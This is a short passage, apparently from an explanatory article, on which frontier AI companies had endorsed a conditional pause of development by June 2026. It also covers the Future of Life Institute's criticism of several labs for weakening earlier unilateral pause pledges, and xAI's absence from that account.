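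By the end of June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if other leading companies did the same, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. FLI does not mention Musk or xAI in its account of these statements. It also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. It does not criticise xAI on this point, but xAI's August framework had contained no such pledge.
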